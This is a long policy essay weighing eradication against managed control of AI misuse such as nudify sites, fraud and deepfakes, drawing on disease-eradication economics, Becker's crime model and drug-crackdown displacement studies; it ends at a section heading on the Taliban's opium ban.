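# Should AI misuse policy aim for eradication or a managed steady state of enforcement?

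## What would it mean to eradicate AI misuse, or to manage it?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. People already use AI to commit fraud, make sexual images of others without their consent and break into computers, and governments worry that someone will use it to build a weapon. Policy can aim to eradicate misuse, which means ending it everywhere and for good, so that the measures against it can stop. Or it can aim for a managed steady state, in which continuing enforcement and defence hold the harm at a low, roughly stable level, with no expectation of ending it.

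A state is aiming for eradication if it sets out to seize every nudify site it can find and counts each one still running as a failure. Nudify services are apps, websites or chat bots that use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. Banks, by contrast, have managed the misuse of stolen card numbers. When Fortune (2015) looked into the trade in these numbers, replacing a card cost a bank around $5. That could be more than the bank expected to lose, so bigger banks often put the numbers on a watch list and waited for someone to misuse one. Online shops also accept some fraud. McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, points out that a shop could stop nearly all card fraud by vetting each buyer the way a firm vets its accountant, but that it would then make very few sales.

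### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials have argued about such targets for more than a century and have unusually exact terms for them. In March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting on the science of eradicating infectious diseases, agreed on five terms, which Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists in order of ambition.

| Term | Result | Where | Do measures continue? | Example |
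|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to an acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | New cases fall to zero | A defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | New infections fall to zero | A defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | New infections fall to zero permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Everywhere | Nothing is left to act against | None |

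Eradication differs from elimination in that it covers the whole world and the measures can stop afterwards. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the definitions of malaria elimination, traces the official distinction to a 1982 conference report, which described elimination as reversible because infection can return from other areas. For that reason, a country free of measles keeps vaccinating.

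Smallpox, eradicated in 1977, is the only human disease that anyone has eradicated. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* lists malaria, hookworm and yellow fever among the campaigns that failed. Smallpox had unusual features that helped. According to *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research*, the vaccine gave lifelong immunity, the virus had no animal host, and the symptoms were obvious enough for health workers to find cases efficiently. Even with such advantages, a campaign is risky. Dowdle lists drawbacks including higher short-term costs, a greater risk of failure, and the diversion of money and attention from other diseases. If a campaign succeeds, control programmes can stop.

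"Elimination" is also used more loosely. The World Health Organization calls a disease eliminated "as a public health problem" once it falls below a set target. For cervical cancer the target is fewer than 4 cases per 100,000 women, and *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* notes that the virus behind the cancer can still circulate after a country has met it. Some specialists disliked the word "elimination", including a speaker in *Comments and Discussion Following Workgroup Reports* who wanted to drop it and said, "I think control is a respectable term." The speaker also hoped colleagues could learn to make control sound exciting and saleable, which suggests why officials use the stronger words.

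A managed steady state is control in the Dahlem sense, which requires someone to decide what level of misuse is acceptable. A bank can set that level for its own losses, but a government would find it much harder to say how many sexual images of schoolchildren are acceptable, and few ministers would try.

### Where the medical terms stop fitting

Dowdle notes that control and elimination apply to non-infectious diseases too, but he does not say the same of eradication. Eradicating AI misuse would be difficult because the means of misuse would survive the last case. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox because the virus remained only in guarded laboratories. But many AI models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot recall them. Copies are on an unknown number of private machines, and the knowledge of how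 to misuse them would last just as long. Even if nobody anywhere made a nudified image for a year, the models would still be on those machines, and a government that had disbanded its enforcement unit would probably soon need it again. The most that policy could achieve is elimination, meaning zero or nearly zero misuse in one place or period while the measures continue.

AI misuse is also harder to see than smallpox was. An inspector cannot count the images a man makes on his own laptop and shows to nobody. Even a public website is hard to judge from outside, because an image's legality depends on consent, which a photograph does not show. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. That day Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's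 ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported a test of ten nudify sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. None of the sites rejected the picture on content grounds. They mostly asked users to tick a box confirming that they had consent, and Mantzarlis could not establish that any further check would stop a user who was lying. On this account, regulators would need either a full view of how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with real images that volunteers have donated.

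And a virus cannot read a court order, whereas the operator of a seized site can register a new domain the same afternoon.

Some of these obstacles may be temporary. Dowdle warns that a disease experts consider impossible to eradicate today can become eradicable if researchers find a better tool. Similarly, in computing, a patch that reaches every copy of a vulnerable program can end one particular attack, but hackers then look for other flaws.

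When officials talk of wiping out a form of AI misuse, they have usually eliminated it in only one place, and often they have achieved less than that. The San Francisco City Attorney, who sued the operators of nudify sites, announced that ten of the most-visited ones in the world were offline or no longer accessible in California. A site that blocks Californians may still serve everyone else, and Californians can look for other sites. The EU's ban covers a far larger territory, yet on its first morning Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy.

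### The harms, and who can act on them

The harms from AI misuse have little in common besides the use of AI. Criminals use generated text, cloned voices and faked video to pose as a relative, a boss or a bank and trick people into handing over money. Nudify services and similar tools produce sexual images of adults without their consent and of children, and the EU's ban covers both. Hackers use models to write convincing phishing emails and find flaws in software. Governments and political groups use AI to generate propaganda at a volume that once took a staff of writers. The most serious possibility is that someone uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon.

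The evidence for these harms is uneven. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about any malicious use: whether an AI system could serve the purpose at all, how well it would do so, and whether people actually use it that way. For sexual images, the websites make the answers to all three plain. For biological weapons, the studies it cites test what models can do. Policy can try to lower the level of a harm that happens every day and hold it there. Where no attack has come to light, the task is to keep the count at zero, much as a measles-free country keeps vaccinating.

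Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that prevention is worth more when the harm is irreversible. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and they may restrict too much. If they wait and respond instead, they can learn from real cases, but people are harmed in the meantime.

Curl and Rozenshtein also map the parties that a law can target, in seven stages that run from chip makers to end users. For misuse, a handful matter most:

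- Model developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can close abusive accounts, as long as the model runs on servers they control.
- Hosts can take a site offline. The companies that register its domain name or carry its traffic have similar powers.
- App stores can remove a service, and search engines can make it hard to find.
- Payment firms can stop it from collecting money.
- Police and prosecutors can seize domains and bring charges, within their jurisdiction.
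- Potential victims can guard against some harms, for instance by updating software or by phoning a relative back on a known number. They can do very little about others. A politician cannot keep photographs of her face off the internet.

Many offenders depend on the same few suppliers for a service or material, such as card processing, which makes it a chokepoint. Mantzarlis found that the leading nudify sites still relied on mainstream firms including Google and Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic. The European Commission has started to put pressure on such firms. It sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudify tools, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want to go further by placing legal duties of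 care on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars.

Pressure on a chokepoint is effective only to the extent that substitutes are scarce. If a site can replace its host within a day, losing the host is little more than a nuisance. The AI model itself can be the least effective chokepoint. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which cannot withdraw copies of the model. Lawmakers could discourage the release of such models, but Curl and Rozenshtein point out that open-weight models may keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies, even though they make it harder to limit what malicious users can do.

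### What can follow a takedown

A takedown is the seizure or forced closure of a website, server network or marketplace that criminals use. In September 2026, Manhattan prosecutors seized twelve domains that sold AI-made sexual videos, with about 1,200 real people as victims. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office promises in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) to keep monitoring the sites so that they do not start up again under different domains.

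The prosecutors feared displacement, the shift of an offence to another place, time, method, target or offender in response to enforcement. A new domain is a change of place. If the sellers moved from websites to private chat groups, the method would change, and if they gave up and a competitor took over their customers, the offender would change. But enforcement can also reduce crime in places or forms that nobody targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This would happen if the owner of a thirteenth site read about the seizures and closed it.

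Counting takedowns doesn't reveal whether customers stopped or moved elsewhere, because the total is twelve either way. Shultz and colleagues therefore want regulators to measure success by prevention. They also found that traces of a site can remain after it closes. When they searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material, 26 members still appeared in search-engine records of domains that had already been taken down.

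### Why drug and cybercrime markets serve as evidence

Enforcement against AI misuse is too new to have much of a record of its own. Police have targeted drug markets for decades, while researchers have tracked prices, purity, arrests and deaths. Online criminal markets are newer but often easier to observe, since researchers can count listings and forum posts directly. The commercial side of AI misuse resembles both. Its buyers are willing, so when one seller disappears they look for another. Its sellers are replaceable, because the work takes no rare skill and an arrest leaves customers for someone else to serve.

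AI misuse differs from the drug trade in some ways. When police seize a shipment of cocaine, the trafficker has to pay for another to be grown, refined and smuggled. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so seizing one copy doesn't reduce the supply. Six of the ten sites in Mantzarlis's test displayed a nude result for free, presumably to attract paying customers, and few drug dealers could afford to give away samples on that scale. Enforcement that works by raising a dealer's costs may therefore be much less effective against AI misuse.

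Also, some offenders neither buy nor sell. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reports that the prosecutors knew of domestic violence cases in which partners threatened to release deepfakes (realistic AI-made images) of their victims. A man who does this with a model on his own computer has no supplier for the police to arrest and no payments for a bank to block, so we can learn little about him from findings about markets.

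The drug record looks too gloomy as a guide because the buyer and seller of heroin both want the sale to stay secret, whereas a person in a faked sexual video has good reason to complain. The Manhattan seizures began with a single complaint, according to Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*. Alvin Bragg, the district attorney, acknowledged that many more such sites were still running, and called the companies that host them "a very consequential place to be" as a starting point. But victims can complain only if they have found the images and know where to go, and Greig reports that some of those who spoke to Bragg's office had not known that anyone could do anything about the sites.

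## When is zero the right target?

The standard argument for stopping short of zero starts from the time that enforcement takes away from other crimes. After Manhattan prosecutors seized twelve deepfake sites, many more were still running. If the prosecutors tried to close them all, an investigator who spent a month tracing one site couldn't spend that month on a fraud case or an assault, and the last few sites would probably be the hardest to find.

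### Where one more dollar stops paying

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked how many offences society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished, and conceded that this was a strange way to put it. His answer was to add up everything crime costs, including the cost of fighting it, and to make the total as small as possible. In the simplest version, E is spending on enforcement and H(E) is the harm that remains after it. The total, H(E) + E, is smallest where

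−dH/dE = 1

Enforcement spending should rise until its marginal return, the harm prevented by one more dollar, falls to one dollar. Suppose the first $1 million a city spends against fake investment sites saves residents $5 million, the second saves $2 million and the third saves $600,000. The city should stop at $2 million, even though some residents will still lose money and a third million would have helped a few of them.

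Becker's own version counts three kinds of loss:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

O is the number of offences and D the damage they do. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p the share of offences that end in conviction, and f the punishment. The factor b converts the offender's punishment into a cost to everyone. It is about zero for a fine, because the state receives what the offender pays, and more than one for prison, because taxpayers pay for the guards while the prisoner loses his freedom. For the conviction rate p, the total is smallest where

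−O_p (D′ + C_O + bpf) = C_p + bfO

Here O_p is the change in offences when p rises slightly, which is negative because a higher risk deters people. D′ is the damage from one more offence, C_O the cost of investigating it, and C_p the cost of raising the conviction rate. The left side is what society saves in damage, investigation and punishment by deterring offences. The right side is the cost of convicting a larger share of the people who offend anyway.

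At the best level of enforcement, some crime usually remains, though less of it when the crime is worse. Becker shows that as the damage from each offence increases, the best conviction rate and severity of punishment both rise. Policy in the United States roughly fitted this. Among seven felonies, those he presumed more serious had higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) argues that society has to forgo complete enforcement because enforcement is expensive. It also considers the harm to innocent people, since an agency could catch most of the guilty if nobody minded how many innocent people it charged. Such errors are a serious problem with sexual images, because a regulator that removed every suspicious image would also remove lawful ones.

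Becker defines damage as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders, so a man's enjoyment of a nudified picture of his colleague would offset some of the harm to that colleague. Stigler rejected this, asking what evidence there was that society puts any positive value on the pleasure someone takes in murder, rape or arson. Without the offender's gain, the damage is larger and the best number of offences is lower, but still not zero, because investigators cost as much as before.

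Becker's optimum falls in the middle partly because he assumes cost curves whose shapes rule out a "corner", where the best policy would be to do nothing or to stop every offence. If the curves have other shapes, a corner can be the right answer.

### When enforcement feeds the trade

Many offences have a willing buyer, and enforcement against the seller then works through the price. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, modelled this with drugs as their example. Sellers compete, so the price equals their costs. Enforcement raises those costs, because sellers lose shipments, pay bribes and want compensation for the risk of prison. The price goes up and people buy less. (The model takes it for granted that tougher enforcement raises prices, which has often failed to happen in drug markets.)

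How much less people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if that figure is below one and elastic if it is above one. The table shows the effect of a 20% price rise at three elasticities.

| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9% | +10% |
| 0.9 | −15% | +2% |
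| 1.5 | −24% | −9% |

In a competitive market, sellers' revenue only just covers their costs, so whatever buyers spend goes into supplying the drug. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, a successful crackdown therefore reduces drug use, but the trade absorbs 10% more money, labour and weaponry than before. With an elasticity of 1.5, both consumption and the trade shrink. Inelastic demand also makes policing more expensive, because more sellers remain to be caught and punished.

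From this Becker and colleagues derive a test of whether a prohibition is worth enforcing. They let V_q stand for the social value of one more unit of the good, which is the buyer's benefit minus the harm to everyone else. Leaving aside what the police cost, enforcement pays at the free-market level of sales only if

V_q < P(1 + 1/ε)

where P is the price and ε the elasticity, written as a negative number. Since the buyer's benefit from the last unit equals its price, the condition amounts to this: the harm each unit does to others must exceed the price divided by the size of the elasticity. At 0.5 the harm has to be more than twice the price. If demand is inelastic and the good has any positive social value at all, the best policy is to leave the market alone, even if policing were free.

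Becker and colleagues took 0.5 as a typical price elasticity for drugs, but warned that the estimates were unreliable. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 35 studies and found a higher average, about 0.9. An earlier review had found 0.33, partly because it combined studies of how much users buy with studies of whether people use drugs at all, which depends less on price. At 0.9, a crackdown barely increases spending, and the harm to others needs to exceed only 1.1 times the price to justify it. The paradox mostly disappears, although individual studies vary so widely that the average is only a rough guide.

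Enforcement against AI-made sexual images easily passes the test. If a nudified picture costs a dollar and the elasticity is 0.5, enforcement is worthwhile once the harm to the woman exceeds two dollars. But the test leaves out the cost of policing, which is the main difficulty when a site can give its first picture away. Becker and colleagues count the buyer's inconvenience and legal risk as part of the "full price". On a free service they are all of it, so making a site harder to find or riskier to use may do more than raising its owner's costs.

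In the model, zero sales can also be the best target. If demand is elastic and each unit does more harm than good, the trade uses fewer resources and society is better off as sales fall, all the way to zero. If policing were free, the best policy would then be to eliminate the trade. In another case, a partial crackdown is the worst choice, and the government should either do nothing or enforce the law heavily enough to eliminate the trade. However, enforcement costs may rise as sales approach zero, which can make an intermediate level of enforcement the best policy again.

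### A tax instead of a ban

Becker and colleagues find that a tax on a legal drug could cut consumption further than the best possible prohibition. Under a ban, the police have to raise every supplier's costs, because all suppliers are criminals. With a tax, they only need to make the underground trade less profitable than selling legally and paying the tax. If they succeed, nearly everyone sells legally, and the state collects revenue from suppliers it would otherwise have spent money policing.

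Australia has tested something like this on cigarettes. Michael West Media's *Tobacco tax cut lit up as black market trade ‘solution’* reports that the tobacco excise tripled in a decade, pushing the average price of a legal pack of 25 past $50. According to official statistics in AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*, the black market's share of nicotine consumption rose from 12% in 2017 to 80% in 2025, and Australians' total nicotine consumption grew by 40%, much faster than the population. These figures are hard to reconcile with a government survey. Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026) reports that daily smoking fell from 8.3% of people aged 14 and over in 2022–23 to 5.6%, and that the share using any nicotine product also fell. Perhaps people who buy illegal cigarettes don't admit it to a survey, or perhaps fewer people use nicotine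 but each uses more. Under either explanation, the black market grew greatly.

This doesn't refute the theory, which requires a tax to be backed by enough enforcement to keep the underground trade unprofitable. Legal cigarette sales in Queensland rose 55% after the state brought in harsher laws against illegal sellers, according to The Queenslander's *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026).

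The comparison is irrelevant to most AI misuse, because a tax needs a legal version of the good, and there is no legal version of defrauding a pensioner or making sexual images of a classmate. The nearest thing to a legal version of those images is software that makes sexual images of people who don't exist, which some buyers might accept. Men who threaten to release faked images of their partners would not accept it, since they want a picture of one particular woman.

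### When it pays to finish

Eradication can cost less than control if a government can stop paying once the harm is gone. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett) treats disease eradication as an investment in which a finite campaign brings a permanent saving. Suppose vaccination costs a country $1 million a year for each 1% of its people that it covers, and the disease dies out once coverage passes 83% (roughly the threshold for polio) and no cases arrive from abroad. Covering 80% costs $80 million a year for ever. At a discount rate of 3% (the rate at which future money counts for less than present money), that is equivalent to paying about $2.7 billion today. Covering 84% costs $84 million a year, but only until the disease is gone. If that takes ten years, the country pays at most $840 million and has no further infections.

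A country that vaccinates 80% of its people is so close to the threshold that it should go over it or, if it can't, save money by vaccinating fewer people. In *Optimal Disease Eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) prove that for diseases that can be eradicated, the best programme either achieves eradication or has a low vaccination rate, and a high rate short of eradication is never optimal. So as the case for acting against a disease strengthens, the best policy can jump from moderate control straight to eradication. Becker's assumptions ruled out this corner solution, in which the optimal level is zero.

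Smallpox shows how much eradication can save. The international campaign cost about $100 million over roughly ten years, and Barrett estimates that the world gains about $1.35 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, a permanent benefit of that size is worth $45 billion, or 450 times the cost. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives a lower ratio of about 90 to 1, which would still be higher than for almost anything else a government buys.

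But the saving depends on every country eliminating the disease. After Botswana eliminated smallpox, the disease came back from South Africa. As long as one country has cases, all the others must keep vaccinating, and that country may have little reason to act. Its neighbours' success has already reduced the number of infections that reach it, so eliminating the disease brings it less benefit for the same cost. An agreement is enough if the country only needs assurance that the others will finish too. If it would lose even then, somebody has to pay it or force it, and the World Health Organization has no power to force any country.

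Rich countries can afford to fund eradication. The end of smallpox vaccination saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, which has a present value of about $5 billion at a 3% discount rate. It could have financed the whole international campaign and still saved far more than it spent. The United States gave more than any other country, but for the first seven years all donors together contributed less than $200,000 a year in cash, and the campaign only narrowly succeeded.

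The cost of each remaining case rises sharply late in a campaign. Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017), in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, studied the effort against guinea worm, which had 25 reported cases in 2016, fewer than ever before and at the highest cost per case. Under Becker's rule, a programme would stop long before that point. Barrett would continue, because the savings come only once the last case is eliminated. Starting early is cheaper because a campaign against a newly emerged disease needs to vaccinate fewer people, so eradication can be worthwhile then even if it would not be once the disease is established.

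### Acts with no acceptable rate

There is an argument for ministers' reluctance to name an acceptable number of child sexual abuse cases, though some would call it political cowardice. Becker's calculation weighs a child's suffering against a taxpayer's savings as if one could make up for the other, but the child receives none of the savings. On this view, abuse wrongs a particular child, and a low national total does not justify that wrong. The figures in such calculations are also incomplete. Becker points out that the official estimate of the cost of murder counted victims' lost earnings but assigned no value to life itself.

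One response is to keep the sum but change the weights. *Crime and punishment social welfare analysis* adapts Becker's model so that victims, offenders and other citizens can count for different amounts. The optimal punishment and the optimal chance of conviction both rise as victims are given more weight. Another response is to accept that people punish for reasons the sum leaves out. In *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control*, Carr-Hill and Stern argue that Becker's model cannot explain the penalties courts impose without some notion of retribution.

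I would not expect either response to settle a budget — the hard cases set one victim against another.

An investigator pursuing the last trader in AI-made abuse images could instead be looking for a child who is being abused now. The principle that no abuse is acceptable applies equally to both cases, so a police chief can't use it to choose between them and still has to ask where one more investigator would prevent the most harm. The principle also doesn't justify every means. A government that searched every phone in the country would find more of these images, but few people who say that no abuse is acceptable would agree to the search.

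The moral argument rules out licensing the act, taxing it, or dropping a known case because the year's total is already low enough. Becker's optimum requires none of these, because it sets how many investigators to hire and doesn't change the guilt of any offender they find.

Declaring a tolerable level of misuse could also increase misuse. If a school announced that it expected a few nudified pictures each term, some pupils would conclude that making one was not so serious. Becker and colleagues' case for a tax assumes that making a good illegal does not by itself reduce demand much, and they admit that the evidence on this is unclear. If the law does shape what people want, a ban has a benefit that a tax would lack. Their analysis of anti-drug campaigns also suggests that persuasion can be worth funding even when demand is too inelastic to justify spending on enforcement, because persuasion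 reduces demand without drawing more resources into the trade. A public commitment to zero is a form of persuasion that costs little, if it works. The choice of target may matter more where a rise in offending can lower each offender's risk of punishment and so draw in others.

However, a government can limit its enforcement spending without announcing a quota of tolerated offences. Banks put stolen card numbers on a watch list, but they don't tell thieves how much they may take. Anyone can infer from a police budget that some offenders will escape, but publishing a budget is very different from announcing that the first hundred offences will go unpunished.

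### The two cases applied to AI misuse

Barrett's argument is much weaker when the measures can never stop. He quotes the public health specialist Alan Hinman, who observed that eradication may be a good investment while elimination may not, because holding cases at zero is extremely expensive if the intervention has to continue. Suppose a country spends $10 million a year policing nudify services, and the remaining harm is worth $6 million a year. A campaign costing $40 million would bring the harm to zero. If policing could then end, the country would save $16 million a year, worth over $530 million at a 3% discount rate. But policing would probably have to continue, because open-weight models stay on private machines and every year there are new teenagers who have never heard of the campaign. If holding the harm at zero took $20 million a year, the country would have spent $40 million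 to end up $4 million a year worse off than before.

Without the permanent saving, Becker's rule applies again, and holding misuse at zero is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents each year exceeds the extra yearly cost. Sometimes it will. If the remaining harm in the example were valued at $15 million a year, holding misuse at zero would save a net $5 million a year and repay the campaign within about a decade.

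A single holdout country is also a bigger problem for AI misuse than it was for smallpox. A smallpox case in one country threatened its neighbours mainly when somebody travelled, but a nudify site in one country can serve customers everywhere. The host country may even earn money from the site, and richer countries have less incentive to pay it to shut the site down, because doing so would not save them the cost of vaccination, as eradicating smallpox did.

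Eliminating some narrow forms of misuse permanently removes the need to police them. If banks stopped accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, for example, cloned voices would be useless for passing that check. Fraudsters would still use cloned voices to deceive grandparents. But each such change takes a one-off effort and brings a lasting benefit, so it can be worth making even when the wider harm can't be eliminated.

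Becker's rule has its own problem with AI misuse, because it requires measuring harm and enforcement in the same units. For card fraud, both are in dollars, so a bank can work out roughly when to stop spending more on enforcement. The harm to a woman shown in a faked sexual video is harder to measure. She may lose a job, and the lost pay can be counted in dollars, but she may also stop trusting everyone who could have made the video. An official can put a number on that, but another could defend a number ten times as large, and the best budget would change with it. The rule still helps to compare two ways of protecting the same people, such as hiring more investigators or removing images faster, because that comparison doesn't require a dollar value for the harm.

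For biological weapons, the aim is zero attacks, but spending can only reduce the chance of one. Suppose an attack would kill a million people and a safeguard reduces the annual chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would save an average of 100 lives a year. Becker's rule could then justify a very large budget, even though no attack has happened and nobody can promise that none will happen. Safety regulators deal with similar risks by setting a probability they will tolerate.

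### A zero to steer by

People who argue about a target of zero misuse often mean different things by it. Officials can use the target to guide their effort, treating every case as a failure worth investigating and continuing to look for cheaper ways to prevent the next one. Or they can expect to reach zero by a certain date and plan their budgets, staffing and deadlines around it.

Polio shows the risk of promising eradication by a deadline. In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate the disease by 2000. *Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?*, an opinion piece against making the same promise for malaria, complained that the campaign, planned to take 12 years, was still running after 31. Its argument was partly about credibility, since member states were unlikely to back a measles campaign until polio was gone. Caplan and Mamo (2024), in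 *The challenging concept of eradication*, likewise warn that long and complex campaigns threaten the commitment of funders, health workers and governments. Yet many people still think eradication is worth its high cost because it would end all deaths and illness from a disease.

A target of zero can also make the count of cases less reliable. An official who has promised to end AI-made sexual images by a certain year has a reason not to look hard for them. Reports will also rise if more victims learn that they can complain, which will make a working policy look like a failure.

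A policy guided by a target of zero still needs a budget, and officials can at least find out how much extra the target costs. *Economic evaluation of disease elimination* (Antillon, Huang and colleagues, 2021) offers a method and applies it to sleeping sickness. The method starts with the strategy that averts the most illness for the money, then calculates the extra cost of switching to one more likely to achieve elimination. A government could do the same for nudified images of schoolchildren. It might well decide that the extra cost is worth paying, and it would know what else the money could have bought.

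## Does pressure in one place only move the crime?

Enforcement reduces crime less than it appears to if offenders carry on somewhere else. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, cites Spanish Harlem in New York, where police put more pressure on street dealers in the early 1990s and drug sales moved from one block to another. If every crackdown only moved crime, a bigger enforcement budget would never lower the total, and a managed steady state would be as unattainable as eradication.

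### Adding up the effect

The effect of a crackdown on the total has three parts:

net reduction = direct reduction − displacement + diffusion of benefits

Suppose a regulator closes a nudify site whose customers made 1,000 pictures a month. Some of them move to another site and make 400 pictures a month there, so displacement is 40%. News of the closure also deters people who would have made 50 pictures a month on other sites. The net reduction is 1,000 − 400 + 50, or 650 pictures a month. Without that deterrence, the closure would still prevent 600 pictures a month, but each would cost two-thirds more to prevent than the regulator would calculate if it counted all 1,000 as prevented.

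The calculation assumes that a displaced offence does as much harm as the original. If the second site published every picture and publication made each one 2.5 times as harmful, 400 pictures there would do as much harm as 1,000 on the first site. Offenders can also move to something milder, and then the gain is larger than the count implies.

Researchers usually measure geographic displacement by counting offences in the target area, in a ring around it, and in a similar area farther away that indicates what would have happened without the crackdown. This works if offenders move only a short distance. Researchers miss those who go beyond the ring, and if offenders move to the comparison area, crime rises there and makes the crackdown look more effective than it was.

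### From Peru to Colombia

Drug researchers call geographic displacement the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Their standard example is coca, the plant used to make cocaine. In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers flew there in small planes, bought coca paste and turned it into cocaine at home. The United States tried to stop these flights with the Air Bridge Denial Program, which ran from the late 1980s to 2001. American radar stations and surveillance planes tracked suspicious flights, and South American air forces forced the planes to land or shot them down. Planners expected coca farmers to lose their customers and give up the crop, which would make cocaine scarcer and more expensive in American cities.

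Farmers in Peru planted less coca, but Colombia's coca area grew from 37,100 hectares in 1992 to 50,900 in 1995, and grew much faster after that, once the programme reached full strength. Growing coca in Colombia spared the traffickers a dangerous flight. Producers in Peru and Bolivia began to make more of the finished cocaine themselves, and smugglers began using a variety of new routes and methods.

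Friesendorf concludes that the programme contributed to all of this, but still wants researchers to drop the balloon metaphor. Air moves by itself, whereas traffickers could move only because the United States pressed some places and left others alone, the trade had no centre to destroy, and the governments concerned had weak police forces. The timing also suggests other causes. Colombian coca was already spreading in the early 1990s, when interdiction was patchy and the United States suspended intelligence sharing for part of 1994.

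Apparent successes can mislead in the same way. Around the start of 1990, coca prices fell and smuggling flights out of Peru may have dropped from five or six a day to six a week. Friesendorf attributes the drop to events inside Colombia, though an official could have credited interdiction. By mid-1992, about 20 planes a day were flying drugs out of Peru.

Statistical studies have found that Colombia grew more coca as Peru and Bolivia grew less, which fits the balloon effect. Dávalos and Morales (2022), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits*, object that Colombia's crop could also have grown because Colombia was destroying less of it.

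### Spraying inside Colombia

Colombia then became the main target. Under Plan Colombia, a campaign the United States helped fund, planes sprayed coca fields with the herbicide glyphosate. The government suspended spraying in 2015 because of the risks to health and the environment. In 2001 the municipalities with heavy coca cultivation clustered in the Amazon region in the south-east, but by 2015 there were also clusters on the Pacific coast and in the north.

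Dávalos and Morales found no balloon effect when they tested for one across 1,116 municipalities from 2001 to 2015, although this pattern looks like one on a map. They related the yearly change in each municipality's coca area to the previous year's spraying there and in adjacent municipalities, allowing for lasting differences between places and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Each extra hectare sprayed reduced new coca by 0.09 hectares in the same municipality and by another 0.07 hectares in its neighbours, where a balloon effect would have increased it. Pulling up the plants by hand reduced new coca by 0.06 hectares per hectare cleared and had no detectable effect in neighbouring municipalities.

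So diffusion nearly doubled the benefit of spraying, but the benefit was still small. The planes had to spray about six hectares to reduce the country's new coca by one hectare the next year. Dávalos and Morales don't know why the neighbours cut back. Perhaps growers feared being sprayed next, since in one set of interviews they mentioned seeing the planes and helicopters at the airport.

Indigenous reserves were an exception. After the government allowed spraying inside them in 2007, new coca increased in the municipalities containing them, and increased even more in the surrounding ones. An earlier version of the analysis, *Is there a balloon effect?* (Davalos and Morales, 2019), used data only up to 2010 and estimated reductions of 0.08 hectares locally and 0.03 in neighbouring municipalities. In that version the exception was natural parks, with most of the increase in neighbouring municipalities.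 Both versions found that reductions spread to neighbouring municipalities, but the size of this effect and the places where it fails depend on the years covered.

These estimates are better evidence about short moves than long ones. A grower who left the Amazon for the Pacific coast would not show up as displacement to a neighbouring municipality. If spraying made coca leaf scarcer and raised its price, farmers all over Colombia would have had a reason to plant more. The model would count that as a nationwide change in that year, not as an effect of spraying. Coca growing may therefore have fallen around each sprayed area while rising in distant ones.

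Spraying also moved people. Dion and Russler (2008), in *Eradication Efforts, the State, Displacement and Poverty*, studied Colombia's departments, which are larger than municipalities, from 2001 to 2005. They found that spraying reduced coca mainly by driving people from their homes. Coca did not increase significantly in the departments that took these people in, which suggests that few of them planted it again. By the net-effect formula this is a success. But Dion and Russler cite research showing that displaced families consumed about a third less than before, a loss that a count of hectares leaves out. They also found less coca where the state had a stronger presence, and recommended roads, access to markets and other ways for farmers to earn a living.

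Cocaine users abroad noticed little of the campaign. Mejía and Restrepo (2016) explain why in *The economics of the war on illegal drug production and trafficking*, which models cocaine as passing through several stages, each with its own inputs. When spraying makes land scarcer, growers can use more labour and chemicals to get more coca from the land they have left. Traffickers can also pay more for the leaf without much effect on the final price. If the leaf accounts for 1% of what a user pays, doubling its price raises the cost of supplying the user by only about 1%. Friesendorf likewise notes that most of the value is added on American streets, so traffickers can make up for losses in the Andes by paying farmers more or financing new fields.

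Drug enforcement can displace more than crops. Garzon Vergara (2016), in *Displacement effects of supply‐reduction policies in Latin America*, distinguishes the balloon effect from the "cockroach" effect, in which criminal groups move to another territory, and the "short-sheet" effect, in which the campaign takes government money away from other priorities.

### The Taliban's opium ban

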